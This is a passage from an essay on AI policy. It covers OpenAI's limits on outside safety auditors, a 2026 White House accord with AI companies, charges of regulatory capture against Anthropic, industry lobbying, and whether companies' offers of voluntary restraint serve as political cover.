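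Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said he had watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance, since OpenAI fired them over the sharing of information with outside collaborators, but they also know the arrangements from the inside.

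OpenAI replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships, according to NPR reporting relayed in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. If they do, the first round will look like a cautious start, but if the terms stay as they are, OpenAI will have gained credit in September from Altman's pledge of access that it never gave.

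Trade secrets are a real difficulty, and a company that made its promise in good faith could have discovered it afterwards. But a company that hesitates to let METR read its messages will hesitate much more to admit inspectors chosen by a competitor, let alone by Beijing. Anyone offering mutual inspection should first have decided internally whether to accept such inspectors.

### The White House accord

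On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and although Trump called it morally binding, no court can enforce it. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, it gives no clear instructions for auditors. More than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access and protection for auditors against company retaliation.

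Among recent AI agreements, this one most resembles the programmes that worked best as cover in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. It is modest, and nearly all the leading American companies have joined. It can also lower the standard by which people judge a company. When OpenAI announced its assessors, it said they supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September.

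But an agreement can only weaken a law that had some chance of passing. Trump had dismissed AI guardrails two weeks before he signed, so the accord probably did not replace a federal law he would otherwise have supported. It could still weaken bills in Congress and the states. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to ask for binding national rules since the summer, which is at least consistent with treating the accord as a first step. If a signatory cited the accord as a reason to vote against a bill, that would suggest it was being used as cover.

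### Lobbying and the charge of regulatory capture

Some critics fear that rules will be too strict rather than too weak. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or one company in it, gets rules that serve its own interests. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups.

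Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, the Californian safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. His reply is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush small competitors, but it doesn't address Gong Ke's suspicion that the leading companies want a slowdown because they lead. A waiting period that binds everyone equally might still suit whoever is ahead when it begins.

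A rule can benefit its supporters and still be good. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits in 1986, when it stood to profit from selling substitutes, and the limits still worked. Someone who suspects regulatory capture should look at whom the rule binds and who could meet its terms, and propose changes. Sacks's charge is a reason to have an agency that no laboratory controls decide on capability levels, which is roughly what Amodei has asked for.

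A company's lobbying is also evidence of whether its proposal is only cover. Much of the AI industry has campaigned for federal *preemption*, which would stop American states from passing their own AI laws. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* described that campaign in October 2025, along with new political funds that supporters and opponents expected to buy industry-friendly regulation. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* listed Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who had sponsored AI safety bills in New York and California, as likely targets of the funds. One of the funds, Leading the Future, soon named Bores as its first target.

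Greg Brockman was one of that fund's main backers. He gave as an individual, not for OpenAI, and he may have changed his mind in the year before he and Altman called for limits on superintelligence. If so, he could ask the fund to stop opposing candidates who want such limits. Until he does, his political spending is a reason to doubt the memo, though not proof that he didn't mean it.

Anthropic does better here. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued over harm they cause. A company that only wanted cover would be unlikely to ask to remain liable. Sacks would presumably reply that a company pursuing regulatory capture would do the same, but his theory would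 then fit almost anything Anthropic did short of opposing regulation.

### What the risk of cover changes

A company still has a duty to propose restraint even if its proposal might be only cover. Otherwise, it could escape the duty by being insincere. A man who owes his neighbour an apology still owes one if he is likely to apologise badly. Likewise, a company that makes a sham offer hasn't met its duty and still has to make a real one.

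The main danger is that the offer will weaken support for a law, and a company can largely prevent this by supporting the law at the same time. Alder could tell both Dogwood, in its letter, and the legislature that a refusal is no reason to delay the 60-day rule and that Alder would accept the rule even if Dogwood never signed anything. Alder's lobbyists would then find it hard to argue otherwise. Alder could also leave the offer open for a fixed period, as the zero option in effect stayed open, so that Dogwood could hold Alder to it later.

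A company that will not do this should at least keep its offer private until someone has answered it. A private offer brings the company no public credit, so it is much less useful as cover. The case for publishing the terms after a refusal is stronger once Alder has shown that it isn't using the refusal to fight regulation.

There may be a few situations in which someone should hold back even a sincere proposal. Suppose a binding law is a week from a close vote, and a senator is looking for an excuse to oppose it. If Alder offered voluntary restraint then, the offer could do more harm than good. Alder should wait until after the vote to write to Dogwood.
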